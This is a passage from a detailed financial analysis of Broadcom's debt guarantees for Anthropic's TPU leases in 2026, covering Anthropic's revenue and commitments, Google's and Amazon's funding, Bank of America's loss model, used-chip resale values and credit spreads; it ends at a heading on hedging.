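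The October deal strengthens Epoch AI's case. On Reuters' figures, about $19.5 billion of its debt is without Broadcom's guarantee, more than four times as much as in June. 董 put the junior debt at about $18 billion and said Blackstone committed to half of it. Together with the June debt, that makes at least $13.5 billion that investors have agreed to lend without the guarantee. These professional investors have a great deal to lose, and they have accepted Anthropic's rent and the racks as sufficient security.

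Tan's claim that the deal proves capital is available also needs qualifying. Some banks considered leaving the talks in the weeks before the deal because they thought it paid too little for the risk, 董 reported. They stayed only after Tan improved the terms. The deal shows that capital was available to a borrower with Broadcom's backing, at a higher price than the banks were first offered, but not how much Anthropic could have borrowed alone.

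Anthropic could also have paid cash. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. This was more than twice the value of the October deal. Critics therefore can't show that this order exists only because of Broadcom's credit. They have a better case about Anthropic's orders as a whole, because the company will need the same cash to pay many other suppliers.

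### Where the rent comes from

If customers pay Anthropic enough to cover its rent, the lenders are repaid and the arrangement is an ordinary lease with a guarantee. If Anthropic can pay the rent only by raising more money from its suppliers and investors, the critics are largely right that the financing is circular.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, Rijo reported, citing the company's amended prospectus. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. The average yearly rent on the TPU lease is 37% of that, down from more than half of annualized second-quarter revenue, so one quarter's growth made the lease much easier to afford.

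*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays a larger figure from Reuters, which reported that Anthropic had about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom. Spread over five years, that would be $32 billion a year, or 48% of annualized revenue. This total is $36 billion more than the $125.2 billion lease. The difference is close to the size of the June deal, so the smaller figure may leave that deal out, but Reuters did not explain how the two figures relate.

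Some of the rent will replace Anthropic's existing spending. Its short-term capacity cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $20 billion a year. Anthropic expects to replace such capacity with cheaper long-term supply as it becomes available, according to Nolan. If the leased TPUs took over all that work, most of the average yearly rent would come from money Anthropic now pays others.

Anthropic's reported loss for 2025 makes the company look less able to pay than it is. The loss was $42 billion (unrelated to Broadcom's $42 billion of notes), but about $34 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors had given Anthropic money in exchange for rights to future shares, and those rights became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose. Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. Its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $8.06 billion.

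The same kind of charge produced most of the net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's business took in $3.93 billion more cash than it paid out over those six months, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Customers have therefore covered most of its costs so far.

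Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the expensive short-term capacity and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation matching programme. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off revenue compared with the previous quarter. Competitors' price cuts could therefore reduce Anthropic's income even while customers use its models more.

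### Anthropic's other commitments

Companies other than Broadcom's lenders also expect payments from Anthropic. By early November, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In September, Reuters had counted at least $518 billion with six partners. The November total covers more contracts, so the difference does not measure new orders alone.

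Anthropic expects to pay about $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026). That slightly exceeds its annualized revenue and does not include payroll. It expects to pay nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion relates to contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves more than $680 billion that is harder to avoid.

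Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts contracted revenue still to come at about $10.8 billion in June. That is less than 9% of the TPU lease alone. Anthropic acknowledged that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

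Anthropic's reserves would still last until the second half of 2030 if revenue stopped growing at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the company paid all its commitments on schedule, and costs other than computing stayed at the spring level of about $5 billion a quarter. Those reserves total roughly $225 billion, counting liquidity at the end of September and the money from the IPO but not the suppliers' purchases of non-voting shares.

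If revenue instead fell by half immediately and never recovered, the reserves would last until about mid-2029. Both dates are rough. The reserves could run out sooner because they include a credit line that banks might withdraw, and because Anthropic will probably need computing power it has not yet ordered. But they could also last longer, since a company in trouble would cancel whatever contracts it could, and some of Anthropic's present costs would disappear as new capacity replaced old.

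An early default caused only by a cash shortage therefore looks unlikely. The later years of the leases are less secure. After September 2027, the commitments average about $116 billion a year through 2030, some 70% more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. Revenue would pass that level in less than six months at the latest quarterly growth rate, or in about three years at 20% a year. The lenders are relying on growth between those rates, and signed chip orders cannot show whether Anthropic's customers will provide it.

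### Google and Amazon on both sides

Some of Anthropic's reserves came from companies that sell it computing power. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In an April agreement, Amazon promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if the companies met commercial milestones, on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In the same agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon.

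Amazon can buy $1 billion of Anthropic shares, Anthropic can spend that money on Amazon's cloud services, and Amazon can record it as revenue. In this respect, the arrangement is closer to what critics describe than the October deal, in which outside lenders supply the money. But Amazon has to provide computing in return, and it loses its investment if Anthropic's shares become worthless.

Google's position is less clear because the reported sums differ. Rijo described $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets, while 董 put Google's promised support at $20 billion. Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the IPO price, and using it would reduce the amount available under a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

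The simplest explanation is that the facility began at $30 billion and 董's figure already excluded the $10 billion for shares. Google agreed to buy those shares in November, so on this reading its new funding totals $30 billion, with up to $20 billion still available. Nobody has confirmed this, but adding the three figures together would almost certainly count some of the money twice.

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud also vary, because the figure rose between versions of the prospectus. It was $111.1 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September, $114.5 billion in the version of 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. These are successive totals, not separate contracts. If Anthropic spends less than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

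The suppliers' funding can be compared with the purchases it might support:

| Supplier | Funding paid or promised | Anthropic's computing commitment | Funding as a share of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion | At least $110 billion | 30% |
| Google | Up to $30 billion, excluding earlier investments | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of notes | $125.2 billion | 34% |

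Even if Anthropic received every dollar and spent it all with the company that provided it, customers, lenders and other investors would still have to pay for about 70% of these commitments. The comparison slightly understates the suppliers' role because it leaves out Google's earlier investments and Broadcom's share purchase. The figures are still hard to reconcile with a closed loop, in which the suppliers' own money would cover most of what they sell.

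Google and Amazon also resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers, and cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. This revenue would be circular if the cloud companies were buying large amounts for themselves, but not if the final customers are outside businesses such as insurers or software companies. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but Reuters did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether either was also a supplier.

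Shareholders would struggle to trace these connections through company reports. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, counting Google's investment and its cloud contract separately. Anthropic and the other company named each other in only four cases, involving Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion. Broadcom's role in financing Anthropic is therefore easier to see than Google's, which may partly explain why Broadcom's role has attracted so much criticism.

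Google also has a role much like Broadcom's. Separate project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's TPUs. A company called Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, according to Epoch AI. In return, one of the developers gave Google rights to acquire its shares.

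After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.7%. Their stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Both companies have strong reasons to help Anthropic through a temporary cash shortage. Broadcom's lenders would benefit more if the two companies bought new Anthropic shares than if they made new loans, because Anthropic would not have to repay money raised by selling shares.

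A lasting fall in demand for AI would weaken that support. Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares and sell less computing to Anthropic, and Google could also face claims from the data-centre lenders. Google would also need fewer chips itself, so it might not want Anthropic's used racks.

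## Analysts' models of what Broadcom and the lenders could lose

If Anthropic could no longer pay its rent, the losses would depend on how much debt remained and how much the used chips would sell for. Broadcom's published limits account only for the debt. For example, the $29 billion ceiling on the June guarantee is what Broadcom would owe if Anthropic defaulted at the worst moment and nobody wanted the racks. Bank of America published a more detailed estimate on 10 August 2026, eleven weeks before it helped arrange the October deal.

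### Bank of America's model

Tom Curcuruto, who follows Broadcom's bonds for Bank of America, modelled the guarantees on the AI XPV Platform. *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, gives his assumptions. He assumed that lenders advance the money in stages, that the customer repays it over five years, and that chip prices fall by 20% a year. He also assumed that if the customer defaults, the price drops by another 25%, as might happen in a rushed sale of a very large number of chips.

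On these assumptions, a rack that cost $100 would be worth $80 after one year, or $60 if the customer had defaulted. After three years, it would be worth about $51, or $38 if the customer had defaulted. Equal repayments would reduce $100 of debt to $80 after one year and $40 after three. The gap between the debt and the forced-sale price is therefore widest at the start and almost closed by the end of the third year.

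Curcuruto calculated how much outstanding debt Broadcom backs (its exposure) and how much of that debt the used chips' value would not cover (its loss).

| Case | Peak exposure | Broadcom's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| June deal, Anthropic defaults | About $26 billion, in September 2027 | About $2.9 billion |
| 20-gigawatt programme, every customer defaults | $370 billion, by mid-2029 | About $42 billion |
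| 20-gigawatt programme, a quarter of customers default | $370 billion, by mid-2029 | About $10.5 billion |

The programme in the model adds two gigawatts every quarter and takes on about $150 billion of new debt in 2027, according to Huxiu's *博通暴跌20%，市场在怕什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. On the June deal's terms, 20 gigawatts would need about $600 billion of senior debt in total. The debt outstanding would peak lower, at $370 billion, because customers would have repaid much of the early debt before the last racks arrived. That peak is almost six times the $64.9 billion that Broadcom itself owed.

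The $42 billion is a modelled loss, unrelated to the $42 billion of convertible notes. If every customer defaulted and every chip were worthless, Broadcom would owe the whole $370 billion, so Huxiu was wrong to describe the $42 billion as the loss in that case. In both the June deal and the larger programme, the modelled loss is about 11% of the debt that Broadcom backs. The model therefore relies on used chips covering the other 89%.

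Bank of America did not think even a $42 billion loss would endanger Broadcom. It called a default by every customer unrealistic, and it expected Broadcom to generate $85 billion of cash in 2027 after investment and dividends, about twice the loss. But that forecast assumes AI companies keep buying chips, even though the loss would occur only if they stopped paying for the ones they already have.

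The bank partly allowed for this in two tests of Broadcom's leverage, the ratio of its debt to its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. In the bank's normal forecast, the ratio falls from 0.8 in 2026 to 0.4 in 2028. The first test combines widespread defaults with the loss of all Broadcom's AI earnings, which raises the ratio to about 2.2 in 2027 and 2028. In the second, nobody can sell the chips and Broadcom has to take all the platform's debt onto its own books. Broadcom's debt minus cash then rises from about 0.9 times earnings to about 3 times by the end of 2028. Curcuruto considered both results compatible with an investment-grade rating.

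The second result is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that Broadcom buys back no shares in the meantime, which leaves more cash to offset the debt. Much of that cash would come from AI sales made before the defaults. The test also ends about six months before the guarantees peak.

Barclays estimated a much larger exposure, about $739 billion by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI-Style Financial Innovation* (2026). The two banks probably measured different things. Barclays' figure is cumulative, so it may count every guarantee at its original size, while Bank of America subtracted what customers would already have repaid. At the June price, with Broadcom backing 85% of the debt, $739 billion would pay for roughly 25 gigawatts. Barclays still thought large-scale defaults were unlikely because the chip sellers, cloud companies and AI laboratories share information and have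 strong reasons to keep one another in business.

*Wall Street's New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief financial officer described the guarantees as "modest" and "low risk" on a call with investors on 2 September. When an analyst raised the $29 billion limit, management confirmed that it still applied to the June deal but declined to give a maximum for the whole programme. Broadcom agreed to the October guarantee less than two months later.

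### The October deal on the same assumptions

Bank of America's model predates the October deal, and the bank does not appear to have published an update. The calculation below is therefore an illustration based on the bank's assumptions and Reuters' division of the debt into $43.5 billion of senior loans and $19.5 billion of junior loans. For simplicity, it assumes that the SPV spends the full $63 billion on chips, that they all arrive on the same day, and that the rent repays both kinds of debt evenly over five years.

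If Anthropic defaults after one year, the SPV still owes $34.8 billion to the senior lenders and $15.6 billion to the junior lenders. The chips would normally be worth $50.4 billion, but the extra 25% drop reduces that to $37.8 billion. The senior lenders recover everything, and Broadcom pays nothing. The junior lenders share the remaining $3 billion and lose $12.6 billion, or about 80% of what the SPV owed them.

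The guarantee formula in Broadcom's filing gives the same result unless it counts future interest, in which case Broadcom could owe several billion dollars.

Broadcom would not have to pay whenever Anthropic defaulted, because a forced sale would always bring in more than the senior debt. The surplus would be $3.75 billion if Anthropic defaulted on the day the chips arrived. It would shrink to about $3 billion towards the end of the first year and then grow, passing $10 billion after four years.

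For the June deal, the same shortcut gives Broadcom a loss of $3.3 billion if the default comes after one year, fairly close to Bank of America's own figure of $2.9 billion. Staged deliveries probably account for much of the difference.

Broadcom bears less risk in the October deal than in the June deal because junior lenders take more of it. Junior debt was 13% of the June deal and is 31% of the October deal. If Broadcom financed the rest of its programme on the October terms, its loss in Bank of America's model could fall from $42 billion to almost nothing, even if every customer defaulted, because junior lenders would bear the loss instead. It is therefore misleading to estimate a loss of nearly $5 billion on the October guarantee by applying the bank's 11% loss rate.

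The October terms are also fairly cautious by market standards. Lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of the value of AI chips, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Senior lenders advance 69% in the October deal, compared with 87% in June. But in loans of this kind, the buyer usually pays the rest of the price and bears the first losses. On the simple assumption that debt pays for all the chips, the junior lenders provide that money instead and bear the first losses themselves.

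Broadcom's margin of safety is small, however. After one year, the senior lenders need the chips to sell for about 55% of their original cost. In the model, the chips sell for 60%. Broadcom would start to pay if chip prices fell by about 26% a year instead of 20%, or if the extra drop on default were 31% instead of 25%.

A slow sale could have the same effect. If finding a buyer took six months, the chips would lose about another $4 billion in value at the model's depreciation rate. Interest on the senior debt would add about $1 billion at the main rate from the June deal. The $3 billion surplus would become a shortfall of about $2 billion.

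The table shows how the loss after one year would divide at lower prices.

| Price of used chips, as a share of cost | Sale proceeds | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $37.8 billion | Nothing | $12.6 billion |
| 50% | $31.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $15.6 billion |
| 40% | $25.2 billion | $9.6 billion | $15.6 billion |
| 30% | $18.9 billion | $15.9 billion | $15.6 billion |
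| 10% | $6.3 billion | $28.5 billion | $15.6 billion |

Once the junior lenders have lost everything, each further fall of ten percentage points costs Broadcom another $6.3 billion. At 30% of cost, Broadcom would have to cover a senior shortfall of $15.9 billion, more than five times Bank of America's estimate for the June deal.

Two days after the announcement, the South Korean article *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다* (김, 2026) reported that Wall Street's stock analysts considered the risk from the new guarantee limited and expected Broadcom's shares to rise. This is consistent with the first row of the table. But shareholders can profit from higher chip sales, so stock analysts may accept a risk that bond analysts would not.

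Any new estimate from Bank of America would now come from a firm with a commercial interest in the October deal. However, banks separate their research from their lending, and the bank's August note lowered its recommendation on Broadcom's bonds. The bank's role in arranging the senior loans suggests that it was comfortable with the terms, although those loans are the best protected part of the deal.

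### What used AI chips are worth

All these results depend on resale prices, for which there is little evidence. Lenders' estimates of what Nvidia-type chips, or GPUs, will be worth after three years range from 10% to 60% of their original value, according to The Unicus Investor, an investment newsletter. Bank of America's assumptions give 51%, or 38% after a default, both in the upper half of that range.

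Three years into the October illustration, the SPV owes $25.2 billion, of which $17.4 billion is senior debt. If the chips sell for 60% of their cost, the top of that range, they bring in $37.8 billion, enough to repay all the lenders. If they sell for 10%, the bottom of the range, they bring in $6.3 billion, so Broadcom pays the remaining $11.1 billion of senior debt and the junior lenders get nothing.

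Available market prices do little to narrow the range. Nishball and colleagues noted that companies negotiate GPU rentals privately and that few reliable price indices exist. There is also no active market in futures or similar contracts that would show what traders expect a chip to be worth in three years. SemiAnalysis sells a rental price index and advice to lenders, so it benefits from drawing attention to the lack of price data, but other analysts have raised the same problem.

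Rents offer a rough check on Bank of America's assumption that chip prices fall by 20% a year. In one example, Nishball and colleagues put the rent of an Nvidia GB300 chip at about $4 an hour on a six-year contract, and started the rent on a one-year contract at $6.75. If one-year rents then fell by 20% a year, they would average about $4.15 over six years, which is close to the six-year rent.

A chip's price should fall faster than its rent, though, because an older chip has fewer years left to earn money. Suppose a chip lasts six years and is worth the total rent it can still earn, ignoring interest and running costs. If rents fall by 20% a year, the chip loses about 27% of its value in the first year and 66% in three years, compared with 20% and 49% in Bank of America's model. With this faster decline and the same 25% drop on default, Broadcom would owe up to about $2 billion in the October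 illustration. The bank's assumption therefore looks slightly optimistic, but correcting it this way would not produce a very large loss.

The rental figures are for Nvidia's chips, but Anthropic will lease TPUs. Many companies already run their software on Nvidia's GPUs, and Barclays argued that if demand weakened in one use, the owners could move them to another. Broadcom's lenders can rely on this much less, because a company that had built its systems around GPUs would have to adapt its software before it could use TPUs, and would probably want a discount. Curcuruto also warned that Broadcom's custom chips had no mature resale market.

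Huxiu compared the chips with aircraft, which lenders have financed for decades. An airliner can fly for 20 or 30 years, and lenders can model losses using resale prices from both good years and recessions. Chip makers release new designs every one to three years, and nobody has yet had to sell gigawatts of used AI chips after a default, so Curcuruto had almost no history on which to base his 20% and 25% figures.

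After a default, the lenders might do better to leave the racks in place and find a new tenant than to sell them. The credit rating agency KBRA argued in *AI Compute Infrastructure* that credit quality depends less on the hardware alone than on how long the whole operation can keep producing cash. A rack already running in a data centre, with power, cooling and staff, can earn rent from a new customer much sooner than one in a warehouse.

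Electricity limits how far this helps. If a data centre cannot get more power, its owner has to choose which chips to run, and newer ones usually do more work with the same electricity. Older racks could then lose most of their value even though they still worked. If power were plentiful and chips scarce, the same racks could stay valuable for years.

### Anthropic's failure or a slump in AI

The case in which a quarter of customers default is much less useful for a programme with a handful of tenants than for a bank with thousands of small borrowers, some of whom fail every year. When Bank of America published its research, Anthropic was the only confirmed tenant and OpenAI was a possible second. Curcuruto listed the concentration of tenants as one of the programme's two main risks. If two customers each rented half the chips, the share in default could only be none, half or all. The October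 deal has a single tenant, so a default by Anthropic would be a default by every customer, which Bank of America called unrealistic for the whole programme.

The reason for the default would also affect the price of the chips. If Anthropic failed because a competitor had taken its customers, the competitor would need more computing power, and Anthropic's racks could supply it. In July 2026, demand was so strong that some GPU providers wanted customers to pay for a whole year in advance, according to Nishball and colleagues. In a market like that, the racks might sell without the extra 25% drop. Without that drop, they would bring in $50.4 billion one year into the October illustration, the same amount the SPV owed, and nobody would lose money on the loans.

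Anthropic might instead fail in a general slump that left other laboratories with spare chips. Prices nearer 30% of cost would then be more plausible, and at that level the October deal's total loss would be $31.5 billion. The model's 25% drop lies between these two cases, so it may be a reasonable average but describe neither case well.

Falling chip prices could make a default more likely. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that it might end up "paying premium prices for resources that have declined in market value". If its rent matched the market when the lease began and market rents then fell by 20% a year, by the fourth year Anthropic would be paying about twice as much as a competitor newly renting similar chips. The leases are non-cancelable, but in a financial crisis they would be among the first contracts Anthropic would want to renegotiate, when the lenders could least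 afford to take the chips back.

A large default would also add to the supply of used chips. Duprey reported that the $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom excludes interest. That sum is well above the total for the June and October deals. If it includes both, the racks under the other leases could return to the market at the same time and compete for the same buyers.

In a general slump, Broadcom would probably face claims under both guarantees at once. If Anthropic defaulted one year into both deals and all the chips sold for 30% of their cost, Broadcom would owe about $13.7 billion on the June deal and $15.9 billion on the October deal, or nearly $30 billion in total. That is about as much as the June maximum alone, but Broadcom's AI sales would probably have collapsed in such a slump, and it would then need considerably longer than eight months to earn that amount.

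Stock News' *AI Chip Financing Guarantees Push Broadcom's Credit Risk Metrics Higher* described the same danger, that in a sharp downturn a chip maker might have to pay tens of billions of dollars while its own profits were falling. The value of a guarantee to lenders depends on the guarantor being stronger than the borrower when the borrower fails. Broadcom has a large software business and other chip customers, so in a slump it would be stronger than Anthropic but weaker than when it made the guarantee.

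Bank of America's first leverage test comes closest to this case because it removes Broadcom's AI earnings and adds the losses on the guarantees. The resulting ratio of 2.2 suggests that Broadcom could survive. But those losses depend on the assumed chip prices, and the bank did not report a version in which the chips sold for half as much. The second test assumes that the chips cannot be sold at all, but also that Broadcom has saved cash for several years. It therefore doesn't cover a default in 2027, before Broadcom had built up that cash, although fewer chips would have been delivered by then.

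### "Hidden leverage" across the industry

Other companies have made promises like Broadcom's, and the same slump could trigger many of them. While Broadcom was still negotiating what became the October deal, JPMorgan strategist Tarek Hamid said the plan added to concerns about "hidden leverage" in the AI industry, according to Stock News. He meant leases, purchase commitments, residual value guarantees and other support that companies do not report as ordinary debt. Hamid thought such obligations could eventually reach trillions of dollars.

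Figures from rating agencies make that plausible. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moody's had counted $1.2 trillion of off-balance-sheet deals, including more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction. S&P Global Ratings found about $675 billion of leases that the largest cloud companies had signed but not yet begun, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Many of the same leases probably appear in both totals, so adding them together would count those leases twice.

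Guarantees are harder to count than leases because companies do not always list them separately. Google reported $811 billion of purchase obligations in the second quarter of 2026. Barclays believed about half of this came from data-centre guarantees, according to Wallstreetcn. If so, Google's guarantees were already larger than the peak Bank of America projected for Broadcom in 2029.

It is slightly unfair to call these obligations "hidden". Accounting rules allow companies to leave many of them off the balance sheet, and companies often describe them in the notes to their accounts, as Fortune pointed out. An investor can find Broadcom's $29 billion limit there, for example, but would find it much harder to discover which guarantees depend on the same few customers and would therefore fall due together.

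The total is also a poor guide to likely losses. Most of it is future rent and purchases, which companies expect to pay for from revenue and which give them computing power in return. Guarantors would probably lose only a fraction of the sums they back.

Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, and they doubt that the largest technology companies can guarantee trillions of dollars of computing equipment. They think lenders will have to learn to judge AI projects without such guarantees, or lending will slow. If guarantees reached $1 trillion on terms like those of the June deal, a general default would cost the guarantors about $110 billion at the loss rate in Bank of America's model. If chips sold for 30% of their cost after one year, the guarantors would lose about $570 billion.

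## What bond prices and credit ratings say about the risk

Bank of America had to guess how fast chip prices would fall and how much the chips would sell for in a forced sale. Investors who lend to Broadcom or Anthropic make similar guesses with their own money, and the interest rate they ask for shows roughly how much risk they see.

### How a price can measure risk

Suppose US government bonds, or Treasuries, pay 4% and a company wants to borrow $100 for a year. Lenders think it has a 2% chance of defaulting, in which case they would lose $60. Their expected loss is 2% of $60, or $1.20, so they need to charge the company about 5.2% to expect the same return as from Treasuries. The extra 1.2 percentage points, or 120 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), are the credit spread.

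The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the chance of default from a spread. Assuming lenders would lose 60% in a default, a spread of 120 basis points implies a 2% chance of default each year. This estimate is usually too high, because lenders also charge for uncertainty and for debt that would be hard to sell. Spreads are more reliable for comparing two debts, or the same debt on two dates.

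Credit default swaps (CDS) also put a price on this risk. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. In July 2026, five-year protection on the software and cloud company Oracle cost 212 basis points, or about $212,000 a year to insure $10 million of its bonds, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

### Interest rates on the chip debt

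The June deal offers an unusually direct comparison because the same SPV borrowed both with and without Broadcom's support.

| Part of the June deal | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Yes | Before the B notes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before the B notes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

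Banks bought the A1 notes at a spread of 100 basis points over Treasuries. Two months later, Broadcom's own bonds due in 2036 had a spread of 105 basis points. The banks therefore charged an SPV that depends on Anthropic's rent about as much as the market charges Broadcom. They probably earned slightly more than they would have by lending to Broadcom directly, because the notes mature much sooner than those bonds and shorter debt usually has a smaller spread.

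As Epoch AI noted, the 2.75-point gap between the A2 and B notes is only an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 notes are also repaid first. For example, if investors would have accepted 7% on senior notes without the guarantee, the guarantee would account for 1.25 points of the gap and repayment priority for the other 1.5. Nobody sold such notes, so the actual split is unknown.

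The gap in returns was somewhat wider than the gap in interest rates because investors bought the B notes at a discount. They paid 98 or 99 cents per dollar of debt, depending on how much they bought, The Paypers reported. If the SPV repays the notes in equal yearly payments over five years, the discount raises the return from 8.5% to between 8.9% and 9.3%. That raises the upper bound on the gap from 2.75 points to about 3.5.

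Even that bound applies only to the amounts investors lent. Borrowing the whole $34.5 billion without the guarantee might have required an interest rate much higher than 9%, which would make the guarantee worth more to Anthropic than the gap in rates implies.

The extra return on the B notes also gives a rough idea of how likely investors thought a default was. Investors could easily lose everything in a default during the first year or two. Assuming a total loss, an extra 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points a year would cover a yearly chance of default of a little over 3%, or around 15% over five years. Investors' real estimate was probably lower, since part of the extra return must compensate them for holding debt that few others would buy.

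They made that estimate with limited information. According to The Paypers, Anthropic did not give investors in the June deal early access to the accounts it was preparing for its IPO. Other investors turned the deal down because the SPV would draw the money in stages, which can reduce what lenders earn on the money they set aside. The 8.5% rate therefore reflects the views of investors who accepted these terms, while more doubtful investors influenced it only by staying away.

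The October deal's lenders could judge Anthropic on better information, so their rates would be a useful check on the June prices, but the parties have not published those rates. The rate on the guaranteed part depends heavily on Broadcom's credit, so the price of CDS on Broadcom gives a rough idea of how it might have changed. That price rose by about 0.9 percentage points between early June and early October. If the senior lenders passed on the whole rise, a rate of 5.75% would become about 6.7%, adding about $400 million to the first year's interest on $43.5 billion. An increase in Treasury yields would add more, as would the concessions that Hock Tan made to the banks.

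The change in the junior rate is harder to predict. Junior debt makes up 31% of the October deal, compared with 13% of the June deal, so any given loss is spread over more junior debt, which should lower the rate junior lenders ask for. If the racks were worth 20% less than the total debt, the June junior lenders would lose everything, while the October junior lenders would lose about two thirds of their money. But the October deal needed more than four times as much junior money, and the arrangers may have had to offer a higher rate to raise it.

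### Broadcom's own borrowing costs

Broadcom's existing bondholders gain little from the extra chip sales but would have to share the company's assets with anyone who claims under the guarantees. They have asked for more interest since the programme began. According to Wallstreetcn, Bank of America found that the spread on Broadcom's bonds widened by about 20 to 30 basis points relative to those of other A-rated semiconductor companies between early June and 10 August. By then, Broadcom's spreads were 30 to 45 basis points above those of Texas Instruments and Qualcomm, which depend much less on AI.

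Broadcom's credit default swap (CDS) spread and bond yield rose further on news of the next deal. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) described the talks on 21 August. Stock News reported that Broadcom's five-year CDS spread rose by about 28 basis points during August and the yield on its notes due in 2031 by about 14. The CDS spread rose more than Oracle's or SpaceX's. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, thought that investors were worried about Broadcom's own exposure and expected it to guarantee more deals. He did not see a wider loss of confidence in AI.

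By early October, debt across the whole sector had become more expensive to insure against default. MarketWatch's *Why Nvidia's stock is dodging the AI credit scare* (2026) compared three companies.

| Company | Five-year CDS, 2 June | Five-year CDS, 8 October | Share price over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 41 basis points | About 132 | Down about 25% |
| Nvidia | About 40 | 84 | Up |
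| Oracle | About 151 | 252 | Down more than 40% |

Nvidia is a natural benchmark for Broadcom because their CDS began the period at almost the same price. Nvidia's then rose by 44 basis points and Broadcom's by 91. If Nvidia's rise measures the general fear about AI, the other 47 basis points of Broadcom's rise are specific to Broadcom. But Nvidia has also backed customers with its own credit, so some of its rise may reflect worry about guarantees, and subtracting all of it would understate the effect of Broadcom's guarantees. The comparison with Texas Instruments and Qualcomm overstates that effect, because it includes some of the fear that affects every AI company. Together, the comparisons suggest that the guarantees added a few tens of basis points, perhaps half the total rise.

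The effect of the October deal is even harder to isolate. The price of 132 basis points dates from 18 days before the announcement, but by then investors had already heard about the talks in August, and Bloomberg had reported on 2 October that Broadcom would support $42 billion of senior debt. The announcement confirmed most of what investors expected, so much of the reaction had probably already happened.

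Investors were also growing more fearful in general. Oracle's CDS spread reached 322 basis points on 19 October, up 70 from 8 October, although Oracle had no part in the deal. By 19 November, American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Figures for Broadcom's spread after the announcement are scarce, and a higher spread in December would not by itself show that investors disliked the deal. A fair test would compare Broadcom's spread with Nvidia's and Oracle's in the few days before and after 26 October.

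The higher spreads cost Broadcom little for now. If it refinanced all its $64.9 billion of debt at a rate 0.91 points higher, it would pay about $590 million more a year, compared with the $97.9 billion of free cash flow that Bank of America expected it to generate in its 2027 financial year. The actual cost would be smaller and would rise gradually, because existing bonds keep their original interest rates.

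The effect on later deals may matter more. Lenders accept a low rate on guaranteed debt because Broadcom can borrow cheaply. If each guarantee makes Broadcom's credit more expensive, the next one saves Anthropic less. That would slow the cycle that critics of circular financing describe, in which rising chip revenue supports ever larger guarantees. From June to October, bond investors became less confident that Broadcom would meet its obligations, even as its revenue forecasts rose.

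### Hedging and the price of protection

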